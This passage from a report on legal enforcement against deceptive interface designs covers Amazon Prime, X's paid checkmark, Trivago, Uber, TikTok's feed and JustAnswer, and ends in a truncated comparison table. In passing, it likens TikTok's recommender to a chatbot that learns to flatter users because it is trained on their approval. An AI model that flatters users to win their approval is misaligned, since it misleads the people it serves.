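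The FTC also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business messages as confidential legal advice. One employee wrote that "clarity is a P&C topic", meaning privileged and confidential. When a programme manager raised concerns in a large email chain, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Judge John Chun found enough evidence of obstruction to let the FTC argue for refunds beyond the usual three-year limit, but he did not decide whether obstruction had occurred.

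The Amazon researchers who documented customers' frustration with the sign-up process were also trying to fix it. In 2024 a researcher there told a colleague that this documentation "will be the thing that loses the case", according to Law360's *Ex-Amazon Worker Said Docs Could Lose FTC Suit, Jury Told*.

### What the judge decided

Judge Chun ruled on 17 September 2025 that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. In the checkout sequences he examined, shoppers entered their billing information on one page and saw the terms on the next. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before getting permission to use that information for Prime. Chun answered that the law requires disclosure before the seller obtains the information, and that no reasonable jury could find for Amazon on this point.

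The violation therefore concerned the order of the pages. Even a clear offer in the same position would have broken the same rule, and the finding of a violation did not depend on any test.

Chun left the questions about manipulation to the jury: whether Amazon disclosed Prime's terms clearly, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether members had a simple way to cancel. He also left open whether Amazon had the knowledge required for civil penalties.

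Each side had evidence that a jury could have accepted. The FTC had images of the pages, survey evidence and Amazon's internal documents, including one that described unintentional enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". Several Amazon employees testified that only a small number of customers joined by accident. Amazon also had evidence that people who see a "No Thanks" link beside a button reading "Start your Prime FREE trial" are likely to understand that clicking the button buys Prime. That may well be true, but the button's wording closely resembles the clearer version from Project Lucent, so the evidence is a much weaker defence of a button reading "Get FREE two-day shipping".

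Chun relied partly on the internal research in ruling that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon. Both had authority over the pages and had repeatedly received reports about customers' problems, and the evidence showed that Lindsay knew a different button reduced unwanted enrolment. The judge left Grandinetti's liability to the jury.

### Four days of trial and a settlement

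The trial began in Seattle on 22 September 2025 with the selection of nine jurors. The next day, the FTC's lawyer, Jonathan Cohen, said in his opening statement that Amazon had enrolled more than 35 million people without their consent. An expert witness for the agency put the number at 40 million, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over ‘duping’ Prime members*. Cohen also said that when Amazon made enrolment clearer, "signups went down, so they undid the changes".

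Another member of the FTC's trial team gave a similar account, according to Katten's *FTC’s Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus on Dark Patterns*, but lawyers' statements aren't evidence. Testimony does support a later part of the story. A former Amazon researcher told the court that Amazon had made its marketing of Prime clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny, according to Yuan (2025), *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*.

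Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, told the jury that the government was complaining about formatting, such as fonts and button sizes, and relying on "cherry-picked" documents. "Nobody gets automatically enrolled for Prime," he said. The company said that unintended sign-ups affected a small portion of its customers.

The dispute was about whether members knew what the button did, so Kaba's correct point that every member had pressed something doesn't settle it. Fonts and button sizes also matter if they determine whether people notice the price. His point about proportion is stronger, because internal documents can show that a problem worried some employees without showing how common it was, and a company with a huge number of customers will always have some who are confused. The most useful figures, such as the share of departing members who said they had never meant to join, are blacked out in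 the public complaint.

The law firm Katten considers the sign-up allegations "insubstantial" and the evidence about cancellation "far more compelling". Iliad, the cancellation process, was certainly easier to explain to a jury because it took six clicks. But the sign-up evidence is harder to dismiss than Katten suggests, because Amazon's own researchers had identified the confusing elements and its managers had seen the results when the company removed them.

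Amazon settled on 25 September, the fourth day of the trial, before the jury could choose between these accounts. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was refunds. According to Willkie (2025), another law firm, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon and its executives had "always followed the law". Eight days before the settlement, Chun had ruled that Amazon broke the law on billing details, but no court decided whether the sign-up pages or Iliad were manipulative.

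## European cases against interface designs

European authorities have acted against checkmarks, cookie notices, shop timers and reporting forms, usually without publishing much about how the companies chose these designs. The most detailed public file concerns the social network X, formerly Twitter. X says it never tested whether the design in that case confused users.

### X's paid checkmark

Starting in 2009, Twitter put a blue checkmark beside the names of well-known people and organizations after confirming who ran their accounts. Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022, and on 9 November it began giving the checkmark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Impersonators soon appeared with checkmarks, including accounts posing as the basketball player LeBron James and the drug maker Eli Lilly, and the company paused sales after two days. It resumed them in December for accounts at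 least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number.

In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission found that X had breached Article 25 of the DSA because its checkmark badge led people to believe that X had meaningfully checked these accounts. The badge looked almost the same as before, and clicking on it still displayed "This account is verified". Subscribers who had shown an identity document were labelled "ID verified", so only the letters "ID" distinguished accounts whose owners X had identified from those whose owners it hadn't. Readers had to click three times to reach a page explaining what the checkmark now meant. X did review applications, but the Commission calculated that X's staff could have spent an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each.

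X also showed subscribers' replies more prominently. The Commission considered this to be part of the deception, because readers weren't told that subscribers had paid for the visibility and could take it as a sign of importance.

X objected that reading a post involves no "decision" of the kind Article 25 protects. The Commission answered that the article excludes practices covered by the 2005 consumer directive, which deals with buying decisions, so it must protect other decisions, including whether to trust an account.

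X also complained that the Commission had not tested whether average European users were misled. The Commission replied that requiring such tests in every case would be disproportionate, and that calling an account verified when nobody has verified it is obviously deceptive. It did cite a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the checkmark still required proof of identity. X pointed out that the researchers had surveyed a small American sample soon after the change.

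The Commission has a strong case about the wording, which was untrue for many accounts, but less evidence about how many Europeans still misunderstood the badge in 2025. Early in the investigation, Germany's regulator had suggested that X's explanation was transparent and that press coverage should have made people aware of the change. The Commission dismissed this as a cursory assessment and argued that news coverage, mostly in English, couldn't have reached most of X's roughly 100 million users in the EU.

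### Where the checkmark design came from

Musk announced the change himself on 1 November 2022, in a post that ended "Power to the people! Blue for $8/month". Sales began eight days later, so the decision to sell the badge probably came from him rather than an experiment.

Before the launch, several teams, including the legal team, warned against it in a long risk assessment that they gave to the people making the decision. A former employee told the Commission that the teams had warned of impersonation and said users were likely to confuse the new badge with the old one. X said the assessment concerned an early version and that it had since improved its protection against impersonation, but this doesn't answer the warning about confusion. In its own risk report of August 2023, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities.

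When the Commission asked X about testing, X replied that "No research or A/B testing was conducted about user perception" of whether accounts with the checkmark were authentic. This answer does not rule out tests of prices, sign-up pages or the effect of the word "verified" on sales. The available evidence indicates that the design was planned, but showing that it was also untested would require a complete record of X's experiments.

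A test of sign-ups would have missed the problem anyway, because the people who pay for the badge mostly know what they are buying. The badge misleads readers, who may never see the subscription page. It is valuable to subscribers partly because readers think it means more than it does. An optimizer working on subscriptions could therefore increase the deception without any mistaken purchases appearing in its data. Refund requests and cancellations, which might have alerted Hopper or Amazon, would not reveal this deception.

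X's lack of research did not help its defence. The Commission can fine a company under the DSA only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it concluded that X "could not have been unaware" of what it was doing. The Commission described X's lack of testing as notable, given the warnings X had received. The decision makes it riskier for a company to avoid measuring user confusion, at least when its staff have already raised the problem in writing.

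X argued, about its own risk report, that companies will put less in such reports if the Commission uses them as evidence. The Commission answered that ignoring the reports would encourage companies to treat them as a formality. Both effects are plausible. The largest platforms have to write these reports, but they can keep their answers vague.

### The fine and the appeal

The Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for the checkmark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for an inadequate public database of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission counted in X's favour that this was the first decision of its kind under a new law.

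The breach had lasted at least 27 months. At the original price of $7.99 a month, €45 million is roughly what 240,000 subscribers would have paid over that period. The comparison is only a guide to scale, since many subscribers wanted other features and would have paid without the badge.

Before the decision, between May and September 2025, X showed European users a banner explaining the checkmark. X said the banner received more than 90 million views, but the Commission considered it insufficient because each person saw it only once, while the misleading badge remained. The Commission told X to stop describing accounts as verified without a reliable check, explain the badge more prominently, end the misleading promotion of subscribers' posts, and publicize the changes.

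It is unclear how far X has complied. In July 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan from X, but the plan deals with the advertising database and researchers' access to data, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The DSA requires such a supervised plan for those two breaches but not for a breach of Article 25. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, has no separate entry about changes to the checkmark.

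X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend the decision. The court's ruling could settle how much evidence of confusion Article 25 requires, which matters more for future cases than the size of this fine.

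### Meta's forms for reporting and appeals

The case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, concerns screens that don't involve purchases. Under the DSA, platforms must give users a simple way to report illegal content and an effective way to challenge decisions about their own posts. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did neither (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

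People trying to report material such as child sexual abuse images or terrorist content faced unnecessary steps and extra demands, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. The Commission also said both services appeared to use dark patterns in the reporting process. The appeal forms did not let users attach evidence or explain why they disagreed with a decision.

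Meta denies a breach, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. The findings are still preliminary after more than a year. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It again criticized Meta's reporting tools, which the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes as inadequate for users who had spotted a scam. A third set of findings, from July 2026, concerns features such as infinite scroll.

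The Commission has published nothing about how Meta designed the forms. Some of the extra steps could have an innocent purpose, since a longer form may discourage careless or malicious reports and give moderators better information. But a platform also has a reason to prefer fewer reports. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* explains that a platform can lose its legal protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly.

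Suppose 1,000 people start to report a post on a short form and 800 finish, of whom 600 are reporting something illegal. On a longer form, 400 finish, of whom 350 are reporting something illegal. The share of accurate reports rises from 75% to about 88% and the moderators' workload halves, so the longer form would do better in a test of either metric. But the platform would also lose 250 valid reports, and it could discover this only by finding out what the people who gave up had been trying to report.

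Meta may never have run such a test. If it did, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the results, because they would help show whether the form filters out bad reports or wears people down.

### Online marketplaces

The largest DSA fines so far are for failures other than deceptive design. The Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It fined Temu €200 million in May after preliminary findings about illegal products, so that fine did not concern the design of the shop. The Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein in February 2026 and Booking.com in October, but neither case has reached preliminary findings. X therefore appears to be the only company the Commission has fined for a deceptive interface under the DSA.

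Temu's interface has changed under consumer law instead. In November 2024 the Commission and a network of national consumer authorities told the company that many of its practices were unlawful. Two years later the authorities accepted the promises described in the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Temu agreed to stop pressuring shoppers with messages such as "almost sold out" and making them play games such as "spin the wheel" before entering the shop. It also agreed to distinguish real price cuts from comparisons with a reference price. Its checkout had not made clear that placing an order meant having to pay, and now has a button that states this.

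Temu paid no fine, but national authorities can fine it if it breaks its promises. The promises also cover all its future website and app designs in the EU. Because Temu changes its pages constantly, this saves the authorities from starting over with each new version.

Readers can't tell from the announcement whether Temu found any of these designs by testing. "Almost sold out" and spinning wheels are familiar sales techniques, so Temu could easily have copied them from another shop. It could also have compared dozens of wordings and kept the one that produced the most sales. The public outcome would be the same either way, because the authorities negotiated changes to the pages and published no account of how Temu had arrived at the designs.

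### French fines over cookie notices

On 31 December 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their French sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but required several clicks to refuse them. On Facebook, the button that completed a refusal was labelled "Accept Cookies". The effect of making cookies harder to refuse than to accept is unusually well established.

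The CNIL reasoned that people visiting a website want to get to its content quickly, so making refusal slower pushes them towards consent. French law requires consent to cookies to be free, and the CNIL held that this pressure made it less free. The CNIL didn't need to show that Google or Facebook intended the pressure, or how many visitors gave in to it.

The cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues, published years later, supports the CNIL's focus on hidden refusal options. Hiding the refusal option had a much larger effect than colour or order.

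The authority gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google responded to the order by announcing a "Reject all" button for its search engine and YouTube, first in France and then across the rest of Europe.

In announcing the fines, the CNIL counted clicks and didn't discuss how the companies had chosen their layouts. Both had the means to test cookie notices, and a test would very probably have shown that fewer users consented when refusing was as easy as accepting. It is reasonable to suspect that the companies kept their old notices because of such tests, but similar notices were common across the web, and the companies could have copied the layout without testing it.

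Companies can also steer users in ways that a fixed rule about clicks does not cover. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google again, this time €325 million. Part of the case concerned Google's account creation process, which encouraged people to choose cookies for personalized advertising over those for generic advertising. The rest concerned advertisements placed among emails in Gmail, so the total fine does not show how seriously the CNIL regarded the account screens.

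### The Dutch case against Epic Games

ACM, the Dutch consumer authority, fined Epic Games €1.125 million in May 2024 for the way the shop in *Fortnite* pressed children to buy. The American case against Epic instead concerned accidental purchases and refunds.

Some advertisements in the game used phrases such as "Get it now" and "Buy now". The EU's 2005 directive on unfair practices lists practices that are always unlawful, including directly urging children to buy something. ACM therefore had to show that the phrases were aimed at children, but not that any child had bought something because of them.

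The shop also showed timers counting down to the removal of items. ACM found that this exploited children's vulnerability to time pressure, and that some timers were false because the items stayed on sale after the countdown ended. A false timer would hurry buyers as much as a true one and could do equally well in a sales test. Only someone who compared the timer with the shop's stock schedule would notice the difference.

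Epic disputed the decision but removed the countdown timers from its shop. In the Netherlands, it also stopped showing players under 18 any items that would be on sale for less than 48 hours. This second change addresses the time pressure directly, because a child who sees an item one day can still buy it the next.

ACM's announcement doesn't mention any tests of the phrases or timers. Games companies commonly test their shops, and the FTC alleged that Epic had tested the obstacles to refunds in the same game. But those obstacles were on different screens, so the allegation is weak evidence about whether the timers came from testing.

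### Why European files seldom show how a design arose

The main reason is legal. An authority that can prove its case by counting clicks, or by comparing a countdown timer with what happened when it ran out, has little need for evidence from the company's experiments. Looking for that evidence would take time and give the company more to dispute. The FTC's lawyers have more reason to find and quote test results, because civil penalties under ROSCA depend on what the company knew.

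European regulators can obtain A/B test results when they want them. The Commission asked X directly about A/B testing. It needed some evidence of X's state of mind to justify a fine, and it found enough in the staff's warnings and the company's risk report. In a case where the deception was less obvious, test results might be the best evidence that users were confused and that the company was negligent.

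The other reason is that the Commission publishes less than the FTC. The FTC usually files a public complaint that describes the case, often with quotations from internal documents, even when the company settles the same day. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the company and issues a press release to the public. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, replied on the Commission's behalf that it could not comment on the findings of ongoing investigations because they were confidential. If Meta offers changes that the Commission accepts, the evidence about its reporting forms may never become public.

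Even a final decision can take months to appear. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission adopted its decision against X in December 2025, but the public first saw the full text at the end of January, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Fabbri adds that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should stay secret. The Commission published its own version of the decision only in May 2026 (MLex, *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026). The text released in January left blank the number of applications X reviewed and the number of people who reviewed them.

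A European case file that doesn't mention tests is therefore poor evidence that there were none. The file on X is an exception for only one kind of test, which the Commission asked about before publishing the answer.

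## Feeds, rankings and prices set by algorithms

In the cases discussed so far, people at the company chose the screen that regulators objected to, even if they used a test to decide. Other companies leave more to software, which picks a hotel offer, a fare estimate or the next video for each customer without an employee choosing the particular result. Two Australian cases of this kind ended in court judgments, so their facts are better established than the FTC's allegations. In neither case did the software learn to mislead anyone, although leaving these choices to software seems closer to manipulation that an optimizer finds by itself.

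### Trivago's "best price"

Trivago's website compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Its Australian television advertisements promised an easy way "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website showed one offer in large green type beside a "View Deal" button and a few others in smaller type. The national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia found in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020) that Trivago had misled people into thinking that the green offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage.

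Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers, whether or not the person booked. Each site bid an amount per click, and Trivago left out offers with bids below a minimum. An algorithm scored every offer and displayed the one with the highest score in green. Its main inputs were the room price, the payment per click and an adjustment to that payment, which Trivago said reflected the quality of the booking site's own page. It also used the hotel's position in the search results, its average past price, how often people had clicked on it, and the range of prices and payments among the competing offers. Another input was the range of Trivago's expected earnings, calculated by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the adjusted payment. The algorithm did not use free breakfast, free cancellation or other features of the room.

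Computer scientists for both sides examined data from three dates in four cities. They agreed that in 66.8% of listings the algorithm had placed a more expensive offer above a cheaper one. The difference was often trivial, with the top offer within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, but in about 11% it was more than 10% above it. In 95.9% of the cases where the top offer wasn't the cheapest, its booking site was paying more per click than the site with the cheapest offer.

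The experts disagreed about how much the payment mattered. The table shows the relative importance each gave to the main inputs.

| Input | ACCC's expert | Trivago's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Adjustment to the payment | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Both could be right, because the ACCC's expert had studied which offers won, while Trivago's had changed the inputs and recalculated the results. Suppose a much simpler scoring rule multiplies the payment by ten and subtracts the room price. One site offers a room for $200 and pays $1 a click, so it scores −190. Another offers the room for $206 and pays $2, so it scores −186 and wins. Someone who studied only the winners would conclude that the payment decides everything. But if the second site raised its price to $215, its score would fall to −195 and it would lose,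 so price matters a great deal too.

Moshinsky accepted that each method answered a different question, and he didn't choose between the methods. Even on Trivago's figures, the payment was a very significant factor. Regulators will face the same ambiguity whenever they ask what an algorithm "really" optimizes. Moshinsky could avoid it because he only had to compare the top offers with what Trivago had led people to expect.

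Trivago's expert also suggested that a high bid might be a sign of a better offer, since a booking site can afford to pay more for clicks that are likely to become bookings. In samples totalling 85 listings, he found that extras such as free cancellation tended to favour the top offer where there was a significant difference. His argument is reasonable, because a metric can serve customers even if nobody designed it to. But nobody in court knew how the booking sites set their bids, the expert hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, and the judge wasn't persuaded.

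### What the judge decided about intent

Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The company had argued for a penalty of no more than A$15 million, and the ACCC for at least A$90 million.

Over almost three years, people clicked about 57 million times on top offers that weren't the cheapest. After allowing for cancellations, they paid roughly A$30 million extra for rooms. Trivago earned about A$92 million from those clicks, at least A$53 million more than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers. The company preferred to measure its gain by profit, and estimated that about A$1.7 million of the A$53 million was profit. Moshinsky treated both figures as relevant and set a penalty that was less than the extra revenue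 but many times the profit.

The judge found that Trivago had designed the website, the advertisements and the algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". He also accepted that the breaches were systemic and a product of the business model. But he made no finding on the company's state of mind, and doubted that the ACCC had enough evidence to prove its allegations about it.

Trivago's employees didn't select the hotel offers that misled people, but they wrote a scoring rule that rewarded payments to Trivago, and they promised the best price. The software therefore didn't discover the manipulation. The same ranking would have been much easier to defend if Trivago had labelled the green offers as partly paid placements. Dropping the best-price slogan didn't solve the problem, because the large green type still implied that the offer was special. If Trivago had set the rule's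 weights by testing which ones earned the most, that process would probably have favoured payments over low prices, but the court didn't need to investigate that.

### Uber's taxi estimates

Until August 2020, people in Sydney could book ordinary taxis through Uber's app, which showed an estimated fare range. Uber introduced a new formula for these estimates worldwide in June 2018. The estimate was too high for about 89% of the roughly 129,000 Sydney taxi trips that followed, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Uber B.V* (2022).

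The formula multiplied the trip's expected time and distance by set rates, but drivers charged by time or by distance, depending on the taxi's speed. That difference may explain the error. Suppose a taxi charges $2 a kilometre when moving and $1 a minute when stuck in traffic. A 10-kilometre trip that takes 20 minutes, including five stuck in traffic, costs $25. A formula that charges for every kilometre and every minute would predict $40.

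Nobody at Uber compared the estimates with the fares people paid. In July 2020, after the ACCC sent it a formal notice, the company learned how inaccurate the estimates were, and it closed the taxi service the next month. Some employees had discussed the limits of Uber's taxi calculations as early as 2017, but they were considering whether to offer fixed prices, before the new formula existed. The judge inferred that the false estimates were not deliberate.

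Uber admitted breaking the law, which a company can do without knowing that its statement is false. Uber and the ACCC jointly proposed a penalty of A$8 million for the estimates, but the judge reduced it to A$3 million. Passengers had paid the correct fare, which was usually less than they expected, and the judge could find no significant loss to them or to taxi drivers. No one had explained why Uber would benefit from discouraging taxi bookings.

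Nothing in the judgment suggests that Uber adjusted the taxi fare formula according to its effect on bookings. Neither people nor software were checking the results, so there was none of the feedback an optimizer needs. The inflated taxi estimates could still have helped Uber, because the app also offered Uber's own car services, which cost less on average and could have looked even cheaper by comparison. Software that tried several fare formulas and kept the one that brought in the most revenue might have chosen the inflated one for that reason.

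Trivago's algorithm displayed real prices, which the company's advertising and layout misrepresented, whereas Uber's algorithm itself produced a false number. Checking a sample of receipts would probably have revealed the error.

### The cancellation warning Uber had tested

The judgment also covers a warning that is more like the Hopper and Amazon cases. When passengers tried to cancel a ride, Uber told them they might have to pay a small fee because the driver was already on the way. Many of them saw this warning within the first five minutes, when cancelling most rides was free.

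In March 2018 Uber tested a clearer message, "You won't be charged a cancellation fee", in several cities around the world. In the United States, cancellations rose by 1.6%. The engineers, product managers and data scientists involved thought the usual warning could mislead people. Two senior managers in Australia received information about the experiments in 2019. Uber had been able to show accurate messages since March 2018, but it kept the usual warning in Australia until September 2021.

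Uber admitted these facts, but not that it had kept the warning because of the experiment. It did admit that senior managers knew a more accurate message might lead to more cancellations and cost Uber money. The inference that this was a test-retained design is strong, but confirming it would require a record of someone deciding to keep the warning because of the experiment.

The judge imposed a penalty of A$18 million for the warning, although more than 99% of the passengers who saw it during the free period cancelled anyway. He estimated the loss at about A$700,000, assuming that everyone who kept a booking did so because of the warning and got nothing from the ride. The penalty was about 26 times that amount. Uber's knowledge and failure to act were important reasons for it, but the penalty also reflected the scale of the conduct, since the company had shown the false warning for more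 than seven million bookings.

### TikTok's feed

TikTok's recommender system, which chooses the videos each person sees, is a better candidate for an optimizer that found a harmful strategy, but the evidence about it is much less complete. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design is addictive and breaches the DSA. The findings cover the recommender as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

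The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) alleges that constant new content shifts people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission says TikTok disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's safeguards weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

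The Commission based these views partly on TikTok's internal data and documents. It also used TikTok's risk reports and its answers to questions, scientific research, and interviews with experts. The public summary doesn't quote the internal material or mention any experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether TikTok tested a version without infinite scroll or, if it did, how viewing time changed.

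Infinite scroll and autoplay are fixed features that people at TikTok chose, and an employee can see them by opening the app. Even if experiments favoured them, they would still be a familiar kind of test-selected design. The recommender is different because its output depends on what each user has done before.

The European Commission addressed that output more directly in November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The preliminary findings concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by recommending more and more of it. The Commission is particularly worried about videos on sadness, isolation and body image. Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that Amnesty International had already documented the problem in two studies of children who engaged with videos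 about mental health.

A slight difference in behaviour can start this process. Suppose a tenth of the videos in a teenager's feed are about sadness, and she watches 60% of those to the end but 50% of the others. Each day, the software multiplies the ratio of sad videos to other videos by 1.2 (60 divided by 50). After 12 days about half of her feed is about sadness, and after 20 days about four fifths. This happens without anyone at the company deciding to show her sad videos, and the software doesn't have to include any concept of sadness. TikTok's real system is far more complicated and may have limits that this example leaves out.

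If the Commission is right that TikTok's feed leads users into rabbit holes of similar videos, the software has learned a harmful way to hold their attention, much as a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them. That wouldn't prove that the feed manipulates people, because viewing time doesn't show whether a lonely teenager watches videos about loneliness because they help or because they are hard to stop watching. A useful experiment would give randomly chosen users a less repetitive feed and ask them some weeks later how they felt and which feed they would prefer to keep. TikTok is far better placed than a regulator to run it.

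The Commission's legal argument avoids much of this difficulty. Its findings on rabbit holes rest on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Unlike in the case over X's checkmark, the Commission doesn't have to show that an interface deceived anyone. It also doesn't matter that no employee chose a particular sequence of videos. The approach suits systems that keep learning, but a finding that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly would be little evidence of how many people the feed had harmed.

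TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The Commission also issued preliminary findings in July about TikTok's protection of minors. None of the three sets of findings had led to a final decision by early December 2026.

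### The parallel case against Meta

The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and that the fine could reach $12 billion. The findings about Meta's reporting forms are separate and also preliminary.

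A regulator can check in minutes whether autoplay has been turned off. Checking a recommender is much harder, because there is no single feed to inspect. Meta or TikTok could remove infinite scroll and still use software that learns which videos keep a particular person from closing the app. The demand that TikTok adapt its recommender is therefore more important for this kind of harm than the demand about scrolling, though it is vaguer.

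### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, let retailers use its software to test different prices on different shoppers. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published an investigation in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the tests were random and didn't use shoppers' personal data. It ended them later that month. The FTC's $60 million settlement with Instacart that month concerned its advertising, refunds and membership sign-ups, not the price tests.

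These tests varied the price and did not change the interface. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see a carton of eggs at $4.00 and 300 buy it, while another 1,000 see it at $4.80 and 270 buy it. The higher price brings in $1,296 instead of $1,200, so the retailer has a reason to charge more. But all 270 buyers saw what they would pay, so the higher price didn't raise revenue by causing mistaken purchases. StubHub's experiment differed because it changed when people learned the full price.

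It seems better to treat secret price tests as a question of fair pricing than as dark patterns, unless the shop conceals something it has a duty to disclose. Some shoppers would presumably have refused to pay $4.80 if they had known that others were paying $4.00, which is an argument for calling the tests dark patterns. But the same argument would apply to many ordinary discounts that shops offer only to some customers.

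Personalized prices would be harder to defend. Software that set a price for each shopper could learn to charge more to people who are in a hurry or never compare shops, and every price on the screen would still be accurate. If Instacart's description is correct, random assignment prevents this during a test, but a retailer could later use the results to target those shoppers. A shop that promises the same prices in its app as on its shelves has a simpler problem. The promise would be false for some customers during a price test, and a regulator could treat it much as the Australian court treated Trivago's "best price".

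## What the enforcement record can and cannot show

JustAnswer is a website where people pay to ask questions of vets, lawyers, mechanics and other experts. The American case against it belongs with those against Hopper and Amazon. It also shows how much outsiders' knowledge of a design can depend on a few paragraphs.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), a chatbot called Pearl tells new customers that they can join for $1 or $5. JustAnswer also immediately charges them a monthly fee, which has ranged from $28 to $125, and keeps charging it until they cancel. On recent payment forms, the monthly fee typically appears only in small print above the "Confirm now" button.

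In 2021 the company tested two new versions of Pearl's final message. One invited people to join "for only $1 plus a monthly plan", and the other left out the words "plus a monthly plan". The longer message got significantly fewer sign-ups, though the complaint doesn't give the numbers. The company's researchers also interviewed consumers individually. Most people who saw the longer message recognized that they would be joining a paid membership at once, and the shorter message made this less clear. The FTC alleged that executives, including the chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig, received both sets of results, and that the company chose the shorter message because the longer one brought in fewer customers.

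Amazon's researchers had also found what people misunderstood, but JustAnswer's researchers studied the same two messages that the company was testing, which makes it easier to explain why the shorter one won. The case against JustAnswer was still pending in April 2026.

The complaint the FTC first published in January 2026 did not show the two messages. It said the company's testing showed customers were being misled, but the paragraphs describing the tests were blank. The FTC filed the full text in April after a judge ordered it unsealed, according to MLex's *Redacted ROSCA complaint against JustAnswer unsealed by US judge* (2026).

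### Nineteen designs compared

The table sorts JustAnswer's message and 18 designs from the earlier cases by how they came about. A "settled allegation" is one the company settled before any court decided whether the regulator's account of the design was true.

| Design | Who wrote it | What selected or kept it | Source of that information | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's hidden "tip" | Staff | Test-selected | FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
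| JustAnswer's "$1" message | Staff | Test-selected | FTC complaint | Allegation, pending in April 2026 |
| StubHub's late fees | Staff | Probably test-selected, under pressure from rivals | Economists' study of company data | Allegation in a 2024 lawsuit |
| Credit Karma's "pre-approved" | Not known | Test-selected or test-retained | FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
| Amazon Prime's sign-up page | Staff | Test-retained | FTC complaint, court order | Settled allegation |
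| Hopper's VIP Support default | Staff | Test-retained | FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
| Uber's cancellation warning | Staff | Probably test-retained | Facts Uber admitted in court | Court finding |
| Amazon's Iliad | Staff | Planned | FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
| Epic's refund path | Staff | Planned, with some testing | Press summaries of FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
| Hopper's later tip screen | Staff | Planned | FTC complaint | Settled allegation |
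| X's paid checkmark | Management and staff | Planned | Commission decision | Decision under appeal |
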